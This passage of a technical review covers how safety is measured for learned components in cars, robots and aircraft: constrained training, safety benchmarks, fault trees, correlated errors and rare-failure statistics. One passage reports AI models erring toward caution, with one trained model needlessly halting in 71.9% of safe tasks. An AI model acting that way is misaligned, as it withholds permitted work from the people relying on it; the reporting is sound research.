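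A fall in coverage alone does not make a car more dangerous. Suppose a network creates ten hazards over some distance and the monitor can handle eight of them, so coverage is 80% and there are two crashes. If retraining removes six of those eight hazards and changes nothing else, coverage falls to 50%, but there are still two crashes. The car becomes less safe only if the retrained network creates more hazards that the monitor cannot handle. C5 must have created more of these, because crashes with the monitor rose while crashes without it fell.

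The simulated cars were far worse than any real product, and the results come from a single course of training. The test also let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash that would otherwise have happened, so the monitor could not cause accidents. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can make a monitored vehicle less safe, but not how often it does. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the learned component and its monitor together after every change, which takes much more testing than assessing them separately.

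## Measuring task success and safety violations separately in robots

A runtime monitor corrects a network from outside, after training. Robot developers can also build safety constraints into the training itself, which requires them from the start to score task success and safety violations separately. In a robot, the learned component is often a policy, a network that selects the robot's next action. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and outputs movements of the arm. Testers have to score the robot's actions because the model produces no list of detected objects in which they could count misses and false alarms.

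### Reward and cost

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step t the robot takes an action and receives a reward r<sub>t</sub>, and what happens next depends only on its current state and that action. The constrained version adds costs, which record safety violations, and gives each kind of cost c<sub>i</sub> a limit b<sub>i</sub>. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, apply it to household robots. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

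$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\right] \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over runs, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count slightly less. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost within every limit.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching a mug and incurs a cost of 1 each time it hits something. The limit is 0.2 hits per run, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Here are three invented policies:

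| Policy | Runs completed | Average hits per run | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.50 | No |
| B | 90% | 0.10 | Yes |
| C | 95% | 0.30 | No |

The completion rate does not distinguish A from B, and it favours C. Only B meets the constraint.

Training usually enforces the limit by maximizing reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. At a weight of 0.1, C scores 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92 and beats B, which scores 0.89. At a weight of 0.5, B scores higher, 0.85 to 0.80. A fixed penalty, like the 50 points that O'Brien and colleagues' robot lost for a collision, is a guess at this weight before anyone has seen how the robot behaves.

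### Household robots trained under a cost limit

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in simulated homes to find objects, pick them up, or do both in one task. They counted five kinds of violation:

- colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees
- disturbing fragile items near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
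- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

They compared the policy with one trained only for task success and one trained with a fixed penalty. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of violations per run:

| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
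| Cost limit | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Compared with training for success alone, the cost limit reduced total violations across the three tasks by 84% and raised the success rate by about three percentage points on average. The fixed penalty did not help with picking up, and it reduced the robot's successes in the combined task by a quarter.

The cost limit also changed how the robot failed. In scenes where almost no run could succeed, the policy trained only for success averaged 71.7 safety violations per run, while the policy with the cost limit averaged 2.2. With the limit, the robot usually explored cautiously for a while and then stopped, so more of its failures were presumably task failures rather than harmful ones.

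These results come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a pick-up policy on a physical robot, but they published videos of it rather than rates. They set the limit at 20% of the violations recorded for the policy trained only for success, rather than basing it on a judgement about acceptable harm. In the search task, this allowed about 2.3 violations per run.

### Why an average limit allows rare severe events

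Suppose a bump has a cost of 1, an injury has a cost of 100, and the average cost per run must not exceed 0.2. A policy that injures someone in one run out of 500, and otherwise does nothing wrong, has an average cost of 100/500 = 0.2, which is within the limit. If the robot does 20 runs a day, it injures someone every 25 days on average. Raising the cost of an injury to 10,000 reduces the permitted rate to one in 50,000 runs, but no finite cost reduces it to zero.

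Zhang and colleagues gave every violation a cost of 1, however serious. They explain that severity depends on context, since breaking glassware in a laboratory is worse than dropping a cup at home. Their formula also permits a separate limit for each kind of violation, but in training they added the costs together under a single limit. Their breakdown of violations per run shows what a single limit can hide:

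| Violation | Task success only | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tight corner | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Obstacle out of view | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile items | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Precarious objects | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Total | 12.010 | 1.770 |

The total cost fell by 85%, while contact with dangerous equipment more than tripled. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five kinds of violation, which is true compared with the network they started from but not with the one trained for success alone. The increase in contact with dangerous equipment may be due to chance, since all the figures are multiples of 0.005, which suggests 200 test runs and therefore a rise from about 4 incidents to 13. But a limit on the total cost does almost nothing to discourage such incidents, because corners and obstacles made up 96% of the original cost.

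The researchers also found that the cost limit eliminated extreme runs, those with more than ten violations. This is useful evidence that the limit prevents repeated violations, such as a robot ramming a door again and again. It doesn't show whether the limit prevents a single severe accident, because that counts as only one violation.

*VLSA* (2025) raises the related objection that such training makes safety a soft objective, with nothing to enforce the limit while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid constantly trading reward against cost by training a second network to estimate the region in which the robot can operate safely. Inside that region the policy optimizes for reward, and near the edge it prioritizes returning to safety. Over five benchmarks, it reduced cumulative cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. The improvement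 is large, but it is again measured as an average cost.

### Do more capable robots cause less harm?

The largest comparison so far is *SafeVLA-Bench*, which scored 24 policies on 22,500 simulated runs of tabletop and kitchen tasks. It has eight safety rules, and a run is unsafe if it breaks any that apply. The rules forbid, for example, making contact with a force of 200 newtons or more, moving an uninvolved object by 5 millimetres, or tilting a spillable held object by 15 degrees. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe.

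In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built hazards such as hot cookware and narrow gaps into 66 simulated scenarios. Violations include the arm entering a heated zone, pressing too hard or coming too close to an obstacle. They ran 50 episodes for each combination of policy, task and setting.

Both studies publish enough to separate four outcomes. The table shows a weaker and a stronger policy from each, with the *SafeVLA-Bench* rows calculated from its published rates:

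| Test and policy | Success | Task failure | Harmful, task completed | Harmful, task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeVLA-Bench* kitchen, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 23.1% | 28.9% | 20.0% | 28.0% |
| *SafeVLA-Bench* kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 44.2% | 5.9% | 37.7% | 12.2% |
| Lyu and colleagues, ACT | 20% | 31% | 12% | 37% |
| Lyu and colleagues, OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 37% | 6% | 15% |

In the kitchen, the stronger policy had far fewer task failures, but about half of each policy's runs were harmful. In the hazard scenarios, harmful failures fell from 49% to 21%, while task failures rose slightly. Lyu and colleagues conclude that capability and safety tend to improve together, but *SafeVLA-Bench* finds only a weak link between the two among policies tested on the same group of tasks.

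The difference probably comes from the rules. A competent robot can steer around a hot pan, but some kitchen tasks may require contact that breaks a rule. When robots moved an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy was unsafe. The rule or the task may then need to change, rather than the robot. Lyu and colleagues also base their conclusion mainly on four policies.

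The rates depend heavily on the limits testers set. With a force limit of 200 newtons, an average of 49% of kitchen runs were safe. The figure would have been 26% with a limit of 100 newtons and 77% with a limit of 500. *SafeVLA-Bench* describes its rankings as largely stable under moderate changes, which is fair on average. But with the 500-newton limit, the policy that had been safest no longer ranked first alone in any of the five groups of tasks.

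To distinguish a slight violation from a serious one, *SafeVLA-Bench* also scores depth. For a contact force F of at least 200 newtons, the depth is

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{F - 200}{200}\right)$$

so 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and anything from 400 upwards scores 1. Each run gets the depth of its worst violation. The policy π<sub>0</sub> had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchen, 12.3% of runs, but the highest average depth. Depth still does not measure harm on a common scale, since a cup tilted by 30 degrees also scores 1.

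There is little evidence from physical robots. In a pilot for *SafeVLA-Bench*, a low-cost robot arm tried 40 times to put groceries in a box. It succeeded 26 times, but in four of those runs the item slipped or fell from the gripper before ending up in the box. With so few runs, the true share of successes that are unsafe could be from about 6% to 34%. One of the researchers labelled each run from video, and the arm had no sensor to measure contact force.

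Separate scores can also help with training. *SafeVLA-Bench* paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position and trained a policy to prefer the safe ones. The policy's share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A success rate could not have provided this signal, because both runs in every pair completed the task.

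### Perceiving a hazard, recognizing it and acting on it

A violation rate does not distinguish between the different causes of a violation. Suppose a robot asked to pass someone a knife holds it out blade first. It may have failed to perceive the knife or its orientation. It may have perceived both without recognizing that the blade could cut the person. Or it may have recognized the danger but turned the knife too late. A perception metric such as recall can reveal only the first failure, because the detector's output is correct in the other two cases. Even then, the testers must have labelled both knives and their orientation.

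*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose AI models on scenes based on reports from US hospitals. The best models from three companies identified the most likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of 319 written scenarios. They did worse on 287 generated videos, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Much of that gap presumably comes from perception, which the written scenarios didn't require, although the videos also showed different scenes.

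Models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for an arm moving at half a metre per second to travel nearly 40 centimetres. In another test, models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a 20-kilogram maximum weight. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

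*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,632 tasks with generated images, and no robot carried out the actions. The model has to choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or proceeding with precautions. If the choice is right, a second model grades the first model's explanation of the risk and then its proposed action. On the 1,092 single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly in 72.6%, also explained the risk correctly in 69.6%, and passed all three checks in 56.1%. When it chose correctly, it nearly always explained the risk correctly too, but about a fifth of the actions it then proposed were inadequate. Explanations are not graded after a wrong choice, so the wrong choices may include many failures to perceive or recognize a hazard.

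Most of these models err towards caution. Claude Opus 5.5 proceeded in only 4.6% of the single-image tasks that called for a precaution or a refusal, but it did not simply proceed in 49.2% of the safe ones. Training can make a model even more cautious. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples and tested it on tasks that show a sequence of images. The rate at which it wrongly proceeded fell from 75.0% to zero, but the share of safe tasks in which it would have made the robot needlessly hesitate or stop rose from 10.5% to 71.9%. Its overall score still more than tripled, from 7.6% to 24.6%.

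Poor perception can increase safety violations before it noticeably reduces task success, so a developer who tracks only completed tasks could miss the problem. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in their pick-up scenes, the success rate fell only from 92.8% to 90.2%, but violations rose from 0.37 to 1.82 per run. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they degraded the camera images.

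### Contact limits as a threshold for harm

For a robot that touches people, engineers can define harm in physical units. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people, limits the force and pressure of contact for each part of the body. The limits for a brief impact are generally twice those for clamping. Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this guidance.

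A force limit also implies a speed limit. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, and m is the effective mass of the robot and the body part together, the energy of the impact ½mv² compresses the spring until the force reaches F. The highest permissible speed is therefore

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{m\,k}}$$

With a hypothetical mass of 2 kilograms, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 200 newtons, the robot may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. Doubling the force limit doubles the permitted speed. Testers can check the result with a force gauge, without assessing the robot's perception or planning.

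The 200-newton rule in *SafeVLA-Bench* draws on this specification, but the benchmark's simulated kitchens contain no people. The rule applies to contact with furniture and objects, and it sets a single limit, whereas the specification's limits vary by body part. *SafeVLA-Bench* therefore calls its limits proxies that cannot certify a robot as safe. The simulated forces are also uncertain, because many violations last only a twentieth of a second and the simulator smooths out short peaks.

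Many harms involve no excessive force. A robot can hand a child a cup of hot coffee, spill water near a socket or leave a pan on the stove without pressing on anyone. *SafeVLA-Bench* does not score heat, actual spills or closeness to people, because each would need additional measurements. Jindal and colleagues include a case in which a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The robot should tell the grandmother at once, but it would stay within every contact limit if it did nothing.

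### Software agents

A similar measurement problem arises for AI agents that act through software. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish completing a task, completing it within the rules, and stopping safely without completing it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score safety as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does slight harm in 4%. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

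## Linking component error rates to a system's safety target

Aviation regulators set a separate probability limit for each level of severity instead of multiplying severity by probability. Each limit is a safety target for a whole system, so engineers have to work out how much of the allowed probability each component may contribute. They can also start with a component's measured error rate and work out the probability that the system fails.

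### Probability limits by severity

Typical limits in civil aviation are as follows:

| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
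| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10<sup>−9</sup> |

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same figures for minor and catastrophic failures under the European rules for aircraft that take off vertically, although the stricter figure applies only to the most demanding category. The rules set no limit on failures that have no effect on safety, so they do not restrict pure task failures.

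### From a limit for the aircraft to a limit for one image

Pai uses such a limit to set requirements for the taxiing aircraft's "No Entry" sign detector, which searches twelve images for each sign. A malfunction of the alert counts as minor because the pilot is also watching for signs, so its limit is 10<sup>−3</sup> per flight hour.

A fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can cause an unwanted event, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. An average flight lasts four hours, so the limit permits 4 × 10<sup>−3</sup> malfunctions per flight. The fault tree assigns a tenth of that, 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, to signs missed by the learned component. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, which halves the share to 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Pai states this share per flight, but dividing by two makes it a limit for each sign.

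The next step is to find a miss rate per image that meets this limit. Pai requires detections in at least six of the twelve images, so the component fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses it in each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The failure probability stays within the limit of 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> as long as p is at most about 12.4%. To leave a margin, Pai sets the permitted miss rate at 10%, which means a recall of at least 90%. The formula then gives a failure probability of 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, a quarter of the limit.

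The calculation leaves out false detections, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Here is an illustration of what they would add. Suppose the network misses a sign in 10% of images and also reports one in 10% of images that contain none, with all errors independent:

| Detections required out of 12 | Probability of missing a real sign | Probability of confirming a nonexistent sign |
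|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |

Requiring seven detections in a set of twelve images would exceed the limit for missed signs. Requiring five would cause a false alert in about one of every 230 sets without a sign, and an aircraft records many such sets while it taxis.

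### When neighbouring images fail together

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. As an illustration, take a miss rate of 12%:

- If misses are independent, the failure probability is about 1.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is within the limit.
- If the twelve images always fail or succeed together, it is 12%, or 600 times the limit.

A test that only measures recall on single images would give 88% in both cases.

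Real images fall somewhere between these extremes. The twelve images span little more than a second, so a faded sign, a low sun or dirt on the lens will affect most or all of them. A fixed network also tends to repeat its mistakes on nearly identical images. Even a slight correlation between misses is enough to exceed the limit. If the network misses one sign in 1,000 in all twelve images and misses the rest independently from image to image, with an overall miss rate of 12%, the failure probability is about 1.2 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, six times the limit.

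Assuming independence also makes severe hazards look easier to control than they are. If the same malfunction were major, the component's share would fall by a factor of 100, but the formula would still permit a miss rate of about 6%. For a catastrophic malfunction, it would permit 1.6%, or about one missed sign in 60 images. A detector with that miss rate would seem good enough to prevent a disaster, but that conclusion requires evidence that its misses are independent.

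Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated series, so the independence condition does not hold. Pai defends the assumption on the grounds that it is used only to write the requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic, dependent images. This defence is sound for the requirement that the whole component fail at most 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> of the time, because testers can check it on complete sequences. But Pai also argues that the requirements meet the limit by construction. For the miss rate per image, this is true only if misses are independent, so a network with correlated misses can pass the 10% test and still exceed the limit.

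Dependence also reduces the amount of evidence in a test set. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar detectors that reject uncertain detections to keep the share of wrong ones below a limit. They checked whether a rejection threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still met the limit in another, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as independent, but only five did when they counted each recorded sequence as one unit. One of their datasets has 6,019 frames but only 150 sequences.

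Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in hardware, where one cause can disable several redundant parts. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309 1B* has a separate section on these common-cause failures. In robotics, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes its safety bound for failed detections more conservative to account for correlation over time.

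### From a confusion matrix to the behaviour of a car

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, work upwards from a detector's errors. They start with its confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. In their example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing:

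| Label | True class: pedestrian | True class: object | True class: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road has 65 cells, and the pavement is next to cell 57. The car has three requirements: it must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, it must not stop there otherwise, and it must not stop any earlier. Breaking the first requirement could hurt someone, while breaking either of the others only interrupts the trip. Badithela and colleagues write the requirements in temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions that must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

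At each step, the detector labels the pavement again and the controller treats the new label as correct. The label "pedestrian" makes the car brake so that it will stop at cell 56. "Object" makes it slow down, but not below one cell per step, and "empty" makes it speed up to its maximum. Speed can change by only one unit per step.

This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A state is the car's position and speed. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of the matrix entries for all labels that make the controller do so:

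$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{y\,:\,s \to s'} C(y, x)$$

Here x is the true class, y is a label, and C is the confusion matrix. Software then adds up the probabilities of all paths that meet a requirement.

One case is simple enough to calculate by hand. A car that starts at speed 10 needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is exactly the distance it has, so it must slow down at every step. Either "pedestrian" or "object" will do for the first nine steps, but only "pedestrian" brings the car to a halt at the end:

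$$\left(\frac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.089$$

The car therefore stops for the pedestrian only 9% of the time, although the detector recognizes her in 67% of looks. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

Recall alone does not determine this result. The table below keeps recall at 67% and changes only how the detector labels the pedestrian when it gets her wrong:

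| Wrong labels | Probability that the car stops |
|---|---|
| All "object" | 67% |
| 3/15 "object", 2/15 "empty" | 18% |
| 2/15 "object", 3/15 "empty" (the original matrix) | 9% |
| All "empty" | 1.7% |

"Object" is a much safer mistake than "empty" because it still slows the car.

Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall for a car with a top speed of 5. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop needlessly. They conclude that maximizing either measure will not satisfy all three requirements, so a developer has to decide how many needless stops to accept.

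This method also assumes that errors are independent from one step to the next, but here the assumption can make the system look worse than it is. If the detector gave the same label throughout an approach, the fast car would stop 67% of the time instead of 9%. This differs from the sign detector case because the aircraft needs only six correct images out of twelve, while the car needs ten acceptable labels in a row. Engineers therefore need to know how the system combines its images before they can tell whether correlated errors help or hurt.

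The example also uses the same matrix at every distance, although a pedestrian 50 cells away is surely harder to recognize than one nearby. Later work makes such models more realistic. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) estimates confusion matrices from 11,108 test images to model a camera-guided aircraft on a taxiway. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error model for each environmental condition, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) lets errors depend on a distribution of environments that nobody observes directly.

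### From a road hazard to a pattern of misses

A carmaker may promise at most 89 crashes per million miles, while its supplier reports that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use these sample claims to show that safety cases often lack an argument connecting the two. To supply it, they pair each dangerous driving situation with the pattern of detection errors that would cause a crash in it. For each pair,

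$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \Pr(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation, errors}) \times \Pr(\text{errors} \mid \text{situation}) \times \Pr(\text{situation})$$

Adding up the risk from each pair, plus an allowance for unlisted hazards, gives a bound on all crashes caused by the detector. Developers can divide a safety target among the pairs as a risk budget, or start with measured error rates and calculate the total risk.

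In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that runs ten times a second. Simulation and a physical model showed that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracking software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so a crash requires at least 5 + 9 = 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames.

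Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate separately in crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres. They added a margin for sampling error and calculated the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, again assuming independence:

| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Rate with margin | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
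| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |

Weighting these by how often each kind of scene occurs gives about 10<sup>−4</sup> per approach. Crowded scenes account for 89% of this, even though they are rare and the detector missed slightly less in them. With only 67 frames, the sampling error could be large, and the formula magnifies it. The next step is to test more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector.

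Salay and colleagues cautiously assume a stopped car at every junction, one junction every 500 metres, and a crash whenever 14 misses occur. Their final bound on the probability of a crash is 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, this allows a crash about every 126 hours of driving at top speed, or one for every 10,000 approaches. The true rate may be much lower, but the bound is too high to show that the car is safe.

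The bound is also too low if misses are correlated. Salay and colleagues write that assuming independence is reasonable for typical cars, but a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one in 10,000 stopped cars were never detected, the bound would double. Salay and colleagues suggest using different formulas for typical and unusual cars, and for different causes of error. For example, rain might disturb each frame independently, while a car's reflective surface would cause problems in every frame.

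The argument counts only errors that can cause a crash, so a detector could stay within its risk budget even if it made the car brake unnecessarily at every junction. It also treats all crashes as equally severe. Salay and colleagues propose handling different levels of severity with parallel arguments, each with its own budget and error patterns. For instance, fewer missed detections may be enough to cause a severe crash at higher speeds.

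### Bayesian networks of causes

A Bayesian network can represent shared causes directly. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows lead to it from the quantities that influence it, called its parents. The probability of any combination of values is

$$\Pr(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(V_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i)$$

Suppose a vehicle has two cameras, each with its own detector. The sun is low 5% of the time, and each detector then misses 60% of pedestrians, compared with 5% otherwise. Each detector's overall miss rate is therefore 7.75%, and if the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same pedestrian 0.6% of the time. A Bayesian network in which low sun is a parent of both misses gives 0.05 × 0.6² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 2.0%, which is more than three times as high.

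In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues built a Bayesian network for platoons, in which automated vehicles closely follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and a monitor called SafeML flags images that differ statistically from the training images. The Bayesian network combines the sign, the flag, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors to give probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the "critical ML failure" state, the vehicle should fall back to simpler cruise control.

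In a simulated case with acceptable speed and distance, the probability of a critical failure was 4% when the monitor raised no flag and 54% when it did. Without the monitor, "fully safe" could remain the most likely state even after the network had misread a sign, because the rest of the model treated the reading as correct.

The 54% comes from the conditional probabilities in the model. Arshadizadeh and colleagues did not compare it with how often platoons actually fail, so it is better understood as a rule for choosing an action than as a measured risk. The sign reader had been right in two of the eight flagged examples. The researchers consider such false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe, but a platoon that keeps falling back loses the fuel savings and smooth traffic that platooning is meant to provide.

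Extending the network to a complete vehicle would be much harder. Herd and colleagues argue that a network covering all of a system's relevant dependencies is difficult to build and maintain, and prone to modelling errors. They instead apply their situation-by-situation estimates to one component at a time. The results for perception could support the assumptions behind planning, but Herd and colleagues have not yet tested linking components in this way.

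### Assumptions about independence, context and severity

The four methods make different simplifying assumptions:

| Method | Independence | Context | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pai | Independent images when setting requirements, dependent ones when testing | One stable distribution of inputs, with no objects that resemble the sign | One level, minor |
| Badithela and colleagues | Independent labels at each step | A scene that does not change, with one matrix for all distances | A requirement is either met or broken |
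| Salay and colleagues | Independent misses in the worked example, other formulas possible | Separate miss rates for different conditions | One level, a crash, with parallel arguments for more |
| Arshadizadeh and colleagues | Shared causes within one moment, but no links over time | Speed, distance, sensor quality and a flag for unfamiliar images | Six states, each with a recommended action |

A component that met its target in testing can still miss it in other conditions. In one comparison by Patel and Jung, a threshold was chosen in clear weather to keep wrong detections to 10% of those accepted. The share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause. Patel and Jung recommend testing again in each condition before counting a target as met there.

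## Estimating harmful failure rates that are too rare to observe often

Retesting a component in each condition works well for failures that happen often. The simulated robot of O'Brien and colleagues had about 4,810 task failures in 100,000 runs with its Safety Function. The 95% confidence interval, the range of expected counts that fit this result reasonably well, is about 4,680 to 4,940, so the runs measure the task failure rate to within 3%. The robot also had seven harmful failures, with an interval of roughly 3 to 14, so the same runs leave the harmful failure rate uncertain by a factor of five.

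### The zero-failure rule

Many tests produce no harmful failures at all. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Demonstrating a limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> failures per hour therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours. A thousand delivery robots running day and night would need 125 days. They would need 342 years to demonstrate the aviation limit on catastrophic failures, which is 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. The trials also have to be independent, so neighbouring video frames can't be counted as separate trials.

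*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this rule to automated cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars match or beat this rate would take 275 million miles without a death, which 100 test cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would cover in 12.5 years. Less severe harms are more frequent, so the same test takes far less driving. It would take about 4 million miles without a reported injury, given the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and about 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, given the human rate of 190.

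Estimating a rate takes longer than bounding it. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ, a tester has to observe about (1.96/δ)² events. A 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A car with half that death rate would need twice the distance.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This is a valid concern for small samples, but it doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula above, and it matters little with 96 events.

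### What a clean record predicts, and what a software change does to it

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long a program with a clean record will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion about the program, the probability that it survives a further time t after running for t<sub>0</sub> without failure is

$$\Pr(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

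After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already be nearly that confident before testing. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process could justify such confidence. Even if all five products built with a method were sufficiently reliable, the same kind of calculation gives a 1/7 chance that the next one will not be.

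Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns because the faults that appear most often are removed first, and each later fix removes a rarer one. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain high confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure. This is a serious problem for learned components, because retraining can change a network's output on inputs it used to get right. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the car ran the same software version. Demonstrating a death rate by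 test-driving alone would take 12.5 years, so no developer could meet that condition.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can combine test miles with other evidence. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the operating record. When the record contains few failures or none, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior.

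Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for only two beliefs about the failure rate X:

$$\Pr(X \le \varepsilon) = \theta \qquad \Pr(X \ge p_l) = 1$$

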